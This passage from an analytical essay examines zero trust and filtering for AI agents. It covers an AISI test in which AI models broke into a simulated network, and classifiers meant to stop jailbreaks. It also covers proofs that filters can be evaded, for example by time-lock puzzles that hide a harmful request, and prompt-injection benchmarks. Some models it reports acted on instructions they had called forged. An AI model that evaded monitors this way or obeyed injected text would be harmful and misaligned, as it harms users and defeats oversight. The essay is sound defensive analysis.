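NIST's practice guide suggests that companies other than Google can adopt zero trust, because its example systems use commercial products. The project ran functional tests, which check whether a system applies its rules. In a typical test, someone with a valid login tries to open a resource from a device that doesn't meet the policy, and the system should refuse. Passing these tests doesn't show that a system would stop a determined intruder.

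Adoption is harder to measure because an organisation can call almost any improvement zero trust. Gartner, a research firm, reported in April 2024 that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, and that the strategy typically covered half or less of an organisation's systems. Together, these figures suggest that large areas of most networks still ran on the old assumptions. The 63% figure is probably too high because the organisations surveyed were describing themselves.

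The White House budget office set zero trust goals for American federal agencies to meet by September 2024, including phishing-resistant logins, complete device inventories and encrypted internal traffic. Meeting these goals shows what an agency has installed, but CISA's tests suggest that this is a poor measure of outcomes. An organisation can have a detection system and still ignore its alerts, or check every employee's login but not its software accounts.

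### The UK test of December 2026

Red teams are expensive, and until recently only skilled people could do their work. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a simulated company network that AI models attacked without human help. These results are the most direct evidence so far on how well internal barriers hold up against a capable model.

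The institute's network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the firm. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and protective software ran on the machines. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

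Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For comparison, SpyCloud says criminals pay about $700 for a single ordinary login.

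Progress was also quick. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking were off.
- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated what it found.
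- The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the machines that control the domain without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

The router mistake is consistent with Wool's findings. One wrong setting in a carefully reviewed network made outside traffic look like inside traffic, which let it bypass the outer layer. The institute's results therefore provide little evidence of how well that layer would have held, and more about the defenses behind it, where the models still had to defeat hardened services. Zorz reports that they did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

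This result is bad news for an organisation that relies on internal walls alone. The walls were better than most companies have, and they delayed the models by a median of 15 hours. That delay is useful only if defenders act during it. The water facility in CISA's test isolated machines within minutes, and a defender that fast would have had plenty of time in even the quickest run. The test of the models had no defenders, so it can't show whether the models would have set off an alarm or could have avoided one.

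The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Most organisations' networks would be messier, which probably means more forgotten accounts and old software to exploit, but also more for a model to search through.

Companies usually estimate how much damage an agent could do by looking at the credentials and tools they have granted it. The models in this test started with only a network connection and no credentials, and they obtained an administrator's credentials. When an agent runs on a model this capable, the estimate also needs to include whatever the agent could break into from its position on the network. That would make network containment more valuable than it would appear from the agent's permissions alone. However, these models were instructed to attack and had no safeguards, and the test does not show how often a deployed agent would try to break in.

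### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare breach rates in organisations with and without zero trust while accounting for their other differences. The closest figures are for the cost of breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2021 put the average cost of a breach at $5.04 million for organisations without zero trust and $3.28 million for those with a mature deployment.

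Every organisation in that report had suffered a breach, so the comparison can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches. It shows only that breaches cost less at organisations with zero trust, and the lower cost may have another cause. A company that has finished a long zero trust project probably also has more security staff, better records and a practised emergency plan, each of which could lower the cost.

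The stronger sources do not establish whether zero trust works better than a perimeter. Verizon's published rankings group breaches by how the intruder got in, not by the victim's network design. CISA's five organisations are too few to sort into groups. Google moved its employees to zero trust in stages, so it could have compared those who had moved with those still waiting, but successful intrusions at one company are rare enough that the comparison might have been inconclusive.

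Premise 6 therefore rests more on mechanism than on measurement. An intruder with one stolen login probably gets less from a network that checks each request, and some individual checks did stop CISA's testers. How much safer a whole organisation becomes, and whether the gain justifies a migration like Google's, are still matters of judgement. Cyber insurers may be best placed to find out, since they ask clients about their controls before a breach and later see which clients make claims. They would have to compare companies of similar size and security budget, and check that those reporting zero trust had applied it to software accounts as well as staff.

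## Theory: what a check at the boundary can and cannot establish

Nobody has measured whether checking each request makes an organisation safer, so the case for it depends on reasoning about how such checks work. Computer scientists developed much of that reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one large computer and some could not be trusted with others' files. Their principles explain what a filter at the edge of an agent lacks. Later work in probability and cryptography sets limits on any filter, and some of those limits also apply to the per-action checks that critics recommend.

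### The reference monitor

Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would use at the same time. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users. Everyone inside held the highest clearance, so insiders were treated as safe by definition, but the barrier could not stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access.

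The study also warned that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the sending machine was secure. Someone who controlled one machine might therefore compromise the whole network. This warning came 32 years before the Jericho Forum and is close to the second premise of the case against filters.

Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. A mechanism that does this job has to meet three requirements:

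- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no way to know that it works in every case.

Anderson tested these requirements on GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The hardware check therefore did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

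An input/output classifier has the same two problems. If it runs only on an agent's input and final output, it does not check the tool calls in between. A company could run it on every tool call, but the second problem would remain, because nobody can completely analyse a model with billions of parameters.

The classifier does better on tampering, because a company can run it as a separate program that the agent has no permission to change. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) calls placement outside the model necessary but not sufficient, since a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls. An attacker may therefore be able to use that text to mislead the classifier without altering it.

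Software that checks tool calls can come closer to Anderson's standard. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one such program, ARM, which sits between a model and its tools. It runs in its own process and applies four layers of fixed rules, any of which can block a call. ARM works only if the model has no other route to its tools, which depends on how the company installs it.

A single tool call can also lead to many actions. For example, it may run a script that opens dozens of files. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and can block one harmful request while the rest of the script continues.

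### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

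Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the requester's authority may have changed since. *AgentBouncer* reuses its decisions for the rest of an agent's run, and can extend an approval for one file to everything in its parent folder. This avoids many slow calls to the model that makes the decisions, but an approval may outlast the circumstances that justified it.

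Least privilege, which later became part of zero trust, limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, designers should list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions blocks someone who will probably complain, whereas people may not notice when a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through.

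### Hardy's compiler

A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information. One customer named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

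The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. It needed the company's authority for the statistics and should have used only the customer's authority for the debugging file. Per-action verification would have the same flaw if it checked only whether an agent may perform an action, and not on whose authority.

Hardy considered having the compiler inspect the file name, the closest thing in the story to a text filter. But SYSX held other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to write there. The compiler would have needed a new rule whenever someone added a file, and the name still would not have shown whether the customer had the right to use that file.

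Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

This solution relies on the compiler to use the right token for each job. Ordinary code can do that every time, but a language model is less dependable. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025).

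*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models carried out an action after stating that the claim behind it was forged. In one fully logged run, the statement and the action appeared in the same response in 25 of 509 executions. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not act after detecting a forgery.

Capabilities would still limit an agent to the tokens it holds. But an agent with tokens for its user's mailbox and files could use them to carry out a stranger's instructions in an email it reads. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of such mistakes. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

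Compared with these principles, an input/output classifier does poorly on most counts:

| Principle | Can an input/output classifier meet it? |
|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering | Yes, if it runs separately from the agent, although attackers may write some of the text it scores |
| Complete mediation | No, because tool calls take effect between its checks |
| Small enough to verify | No, because people can test it on examples but cannot analyse every case |
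| Least privilege | No, because blocking a message leaves the agent's credentials unchanged |
| Fail-safe defaults | In principle, by allowing only approved kinds of text, which would make a general assistant much less useful |
| Keeping sources of authority apart | No, although it may recognise some injected instructions |

The failures on complete mediation and least privilege come from the classifier's position and purpose, so better training would not fix them.

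### What a firewall and a classifier examine

A basic firewall that allows email from a certain server will pass both an invoice and an extortion demand. A classifier has a good chance of catching the demand, which is a reason to doubt that filters will fail at the same rate as firewalls.

But neither normally has information about the current state of the systems an agent acts on. An instruction to delete the customer table is routine on a test copy of the database but ruinous on the live one. Sending a report to the project mailing list is harmless until someone adds a competitor's address. Paying an invoice is correct the first time, but paying it again loses money. The text is identical in both cases of each example, so a classifier that scores only the text must give both the same answer.

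A company could supply the missing facts, for example by telling the classifier which database is connected. The classifier would then depend on the source of those facts, and the facts could change between the check and the action. A check next to the database can look them up at the moment of deletion. This is the strongest theoretical argument for NIST's advice to move checkpoints close to what they protect.

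Even a check at the boundary lacks some of the facts it needs. According to *Kairos* (2026), whether an action is authorised often depends on provenance, which a monitor can only approximate, and on the user's intent, which it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that must either allow or block each action will therefore block some legitimate work or allow some attacks. *Agenra* (2026) describes a simpler failure. If an attacker has changed an address in the company directory, a monitor can correctly apply its rule about looking up recipients and still let the agent send a document to the attacker.

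### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A check catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Each day it will block about 100 harmless actions and usually the harmful one, so only about 1% of the actions it blocks will be harmful.

The general formula uses *p* for the share of actions that are harmful, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

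genuine share of alarms = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Eliminating misses would raise the share of alarms that are genuine only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects network intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor and that the rate needed might be too low to achieve.

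Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) illustrate the problem with a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions that leave ten records each, and a single security officer. On a day with two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 intrusion records and flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alarms, which one person could handle. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10,000.

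The burden of false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If a person spends three minutes on each of the 101 alarms in the agent example, the work takes about five hours a day. Target's security team ignored far fewer alarms than that. If the agent instead finds another way to do the task, a false alarm may delay it by a few seconds, but an attacker who has influenced the agent also gets another try.

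A second check on the blocked actions, with the same error rates, would clear 99 of the 100 false alarms and keep nearly all the true ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be genuine. The combined miss rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models trained on similar data.

### Repeated tries

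An attacker needs only one success. If each try has the same chance *m* of getting past the check, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries gets through is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through in ten tries, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Lowering the miss rate to 0.1% reduces the chance after 100 tries to about 10%. An attacker needs roughly 0.69 divided by the miss rate to have a 50% chance, so cutting the miss rate tenfold means ten times as many tries. That helps when each try is expensive or likely to expose the attacker, but sending an agent another email costs almost nothing.

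Attempts are often not independent. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending a blocked message again achieves nothing, and rewording it may not help much either. Imagine a filter that always catches 99 kinds of attack and always misses the hundredth. If the kinds are equally common, its average miss rate is 1%. But the formula overstates the risk from someone who keeps trying variations on a kind the filter catches, because none of those attempts will succeed.

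It understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal, because the chance of success rises with every try. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test messages in private and send only the one that works. The defender can limit *k*, for example by suspending an account after five blocked requests. That works better against a registered user than against strangers who can keep sending email from new addresses.

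### The filtering theorem

Better training can lower a classifier's miss rate, but cryptographers have proved that some models would defeat any practical filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the first version of the proof, and *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) contains a revised one.

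For filters on a model's input, the main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model takes time *t*, the filter has at most about *t*^*ε*, where *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half, a filter for a model that took a million steps would have only a thousand.
- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
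- Ordinary prompts are highly varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

The standard time-lock puzzle starts with two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The setter publishes their product *n* and another number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. A solver has to square *r* a total of *t* times, taking the remainder at each step. The setter can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

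For example, take *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The setter divides 1,024 by 20, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With large primes, cryptographers believe that solvers have no such shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers. The proof replaces those numbers, in a program that writes innocent prompts, with a puzzle that hides a harmful request. The puzzle looks random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. A specially constructed model can recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it and carry out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can do almost no better than guess which prompts are harmful. To block them reliably, it would have to block ordinary prompts as well.

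Some variants defeat even a much slower filter, whose running time can grow as any fixed power of the problem size. However, these variants require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

The theorem about output filters shows that for any harmless model, there is another whose outputs are harmful by some measure that the filter has no access to, such as the eventual effect of an answer in the world. No efficient filter can tell these outputs apart from the harmless model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that a measure of harm that could be computed would itself be a filter, so the proof has to keep the two separate.

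Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. They conclude that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to carry it out.

They also draw the broad practical conclusion that filtering needs access to a model's internals and about as much computing power as the model itself. The theorem supports this if a company must defend against every possible model, including one built to defeat the filter, but supports it much less if the model is an ordinary one. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that the harmful model in the proof is a new one built around the original, and that the result does not show that an honestly trained model is already vulnerable.

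Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That history is a good reason for caution with a model from a developer the company does not trust. But a worst-case theorem is compatible with Llama Guard missing 20% or 0.01% of attacks on an ordinary agent in everyday use, and only experiments can show which is closer.

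The assumption about speed is realistic for current products. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, because a large filter would add cost and delay. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that a filter under such limits cannot simulate long chains of reasoning or detailed real-world consequences.

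Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that if a company paid for a filter as capable as the model, it could use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and that someone would still have to make the filter safe. The first point is weaker for agents. A company might sensibly use a second copy of the same model as a checker, because the copy would have a narrower job and no tools.

Another option, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, is to monitor the model's internal states while it works. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) favours this because external filters cannot access what happens inside the model. It also argues that by the time an external filter checks a response, a prompt injection has already succeeded. That seems too strong for a chatbot, since the filter can still block the response before anyone sees it. The claim is fair for an agent that has already taken a harmful action,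 such as deleting files, before the filter checks its response.

For agents, the input theorem is a stronger argument against filters at the edge than against checks on actions. A puzzle can hide a request from a filter, but the agent must eventually send the database a command it can execute. If that command is a deletion, a rule that forbids deletions can block it without detecting the hidden request. The output theorem is a more serious problem for checks on actions, because they may have no more information than a filter about harm that appears months later.

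### Harmless parts and a forbidden whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that filtering has limits that better classifiers cannot remove. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Classifiers could still be useful, just as antivirus software is useful even though it cannot recognise every malicious program.

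Their argument about composition is more relevant to agents. Harmless parts may be joined into a harmful whole. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can be built from functions that each have ordinary uses. If a user requests the functions in separate conversations, a filter that examines one answer at a time has no access to the other parts or to the user's plan for joining them. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to an Isaac Asimov plot in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

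Even if a filter permitted only two possible outputs, a long enough series of them could spell out any message, as dots and dashes do in Morse code. To rule this out, a filter that judges each output separately would have to permit only one possible output.

Composition is not always a practical danger, because the user has to know how to join the parts, and sometimes that requires already knowing the whole. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has not helped anyone write a dangerous recipe. But Glukhov and colleagues point out that a tool, such as one that sends email, may be able to combine harmless outputs into harmful behaviour. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem and controlling which users and data sources can reach which tools.

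### The same objections to per-action checks

Moving a classifier from the edge to each tool call does not improve its error rates, and it creates more chances for a false alarm. If a harmless task takes 200 tool calls and each check has a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, assuming independent errors. With one check on the input and one on the output, the chance would be about 2%. A company that checks every tool call therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate per check than a company that filters only at the edge.

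More checks can also help the defender. Suppose an attack needs three harmful steps: reading a confidential file, opening a connection to an outside server and sending the file. If each check misses 1% of harmful steps and the errors are independent, the attack succeeds once in a million tries. In practice the errors will probably be related, because the same misleading email may make all three steps look legitimate to a model checking them.

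A fixed rule avoids the problem of repeated attempts in the cases it covers. If the software works correctly, a $50,000 invoice limit will reject a $60,000 invoice the thousandth time as reliably as the first, because it checks the amount instead of estimating harm. However, as *Agenra* notes, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

Composition also gets around fixed rules that don't take earlier actions into account. The purchasing contract in the O'Reilly essay requires human approval for any invoice above $10,000. An agent could split a $45,000 purchase into five invoices of $9,000, and none would need approval. A running total for each vendor would catch this, but catching the same $45,000 spread across five vendors, or five agents, would require a different total.

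## Experiments on input and output classifiers

The strongest experimental evidence for filters comes from Anthropic, which uses them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters now require little compute and are very hard to bypass. Results for agents and prompt injection are much less consistent.

### Constitutional Classifiers

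Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions.

The system has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Both are language models further trained on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The list covers both harmless subjects, such as high-school chemistry and common medicines, and harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

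The constitution guides the production of training examples:

1. A model without safety training writes questions on each subject in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. A model also writes new attacks.
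4. The developers add a pool of harmless text, which teaches the classifiers to leave ordinary requests alone.

If a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

The output classifier scores the response after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each score estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if a score crosses a threshold. For a response of *T* tokens, training reduces this total:

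λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in predicting *y* from the first *t* tokens), for *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The first term, with weight λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting text in general. The second term rewards it for recognising a harmful response early.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and the programme paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

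On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make any product useless. The team then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of harmless subjects. In automated tests, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

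The bounty result and the low refusal rate come from different systems, though people often cite them together. The bounty participants spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never attacked the practical version, which had the low refusal rate. Anthropic also says that a bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, whereas the 2025 paper reports none for the prototype.

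### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

The first generation of classifiers judged prompts and responses separately, but further testing showed that a classifier could recognize some harmful exchanges only by reading both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response in the context of the prompt. This cut the rate of serious flaws by about half but took 50% more compute to run.

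To lower the cost, they used a probe that screens all traffic. As a model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

In this formula, *ψ* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier learns *W* and *b* during training. It averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word does not stop a harmless response.

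The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already has to calculate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so its threshold can be low. But an exchange that the probe scores as safe never reaches the stronger classifier.

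Anthropic ran the system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Testers attacked each design, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them.

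| Design | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

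Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

The final design clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found between three and four, so the difference could easily be luck. The bounty terms, target questions and guarded models also changed between tests. The probe probably accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the older design's rate was only 0.073% in the newer comparison.

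Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools. Such tools have improved quickly since then, so a figure in human hours may overstate how long a filter would resist attack now.

The probe uses the model's internal states, so the filtering theorem does not apply to it. The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier also overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining different kinds of check therefore provides some of the benefit that independent checks would provide in theory.

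Anthropic now relies heavily on these safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, and that Fable can be released to everyone because it has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless work because the company chose a wider safety margin while it improves them.

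### Prompt injection against agents

Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which hinders an attacker who wants expert chemistry help. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. An outsider who attacks an agent wants it to take an action, such as forwarding a file. Forwarding a file takes much less skill, so a similar loss of capability would protect an agent less.

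Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, runs the best-known measurements. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on what happened before.

The measured figure is lower than the 9.5% that 100 independent tries would give at a rate of 0.1%, but rounding could explain the difference. A true rate of 0.05% also rounds to 0.1%, and would give about 4.9% after 100 tries.

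Claude models nearly saturated that benchmark, so Anthropic replaced it with one developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with a single attempt and 5.5% of the time after 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

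If the tries were independent, the rates would be 7.2% for Opus 4.8 and 3.0% for Opus 5, and rounding is too small to explain these gaps. Some scenarios or attacks probably account for many of the failures. This matters to a company choosing a model because an average can hide a weak spot. The average would also be 2.0% if one scenario failed 56% of the time and the other 27 never failed.

The system cards of autumn 2026 report further progress against injection. Anthropic's card of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. In October, the budget model Claude Haiku 5.5 also became much better at ignoring hidden commands, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better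 at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Companies may use budget models for large volumes of routine agent work, so this improvement could reach many deployments.

But an agent can become harder for outsiders to hijack through injection while also becoming easier for insiders to misuse. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own user less often than any other model in the same set of tests.

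Much of this progress comes from the models rather than the filters around them. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Measuring what safeguards add requires running the same attacks with and without them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. When that model operated a computer's screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding setting, no attack succeeded. For that older model, attack success depended far more on the kind of work the agent did than on the safeguards.

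Browser agents have improved since then. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

### Stand-alone detectors

A company that uses another developer's model can install an injection detector, a small classifier that checks each tool result before the agent receives it. If the detector finds a planted instruction, it drops the result or stops the task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these detectors on the kind of text that agents handle and found that they varied enormously.

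Liu used two existing sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, while τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Each includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attack, which guaranteed that every result was harmless. Then Liu planted instructions in the data, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as injected.

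Some detectors often flagged harmless content. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless results, enough to block 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a message confirming a password change.

False alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to false alarms on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Tool results, however, are often lists of labels and values. When Liu removed the labels in one test, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

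For a fair comparison of miss rates, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless results.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms, at the default setting | AgentDojo injections caught, at 1% false alarms | τ-bench injections caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
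| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a third benchmark, BIPIA, where it had been judged effective in an earlier comparison. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Training on these attacks did not help PIGuard detect them in τ-bench, where it caught 52.1% of them and 55.8% of the others.

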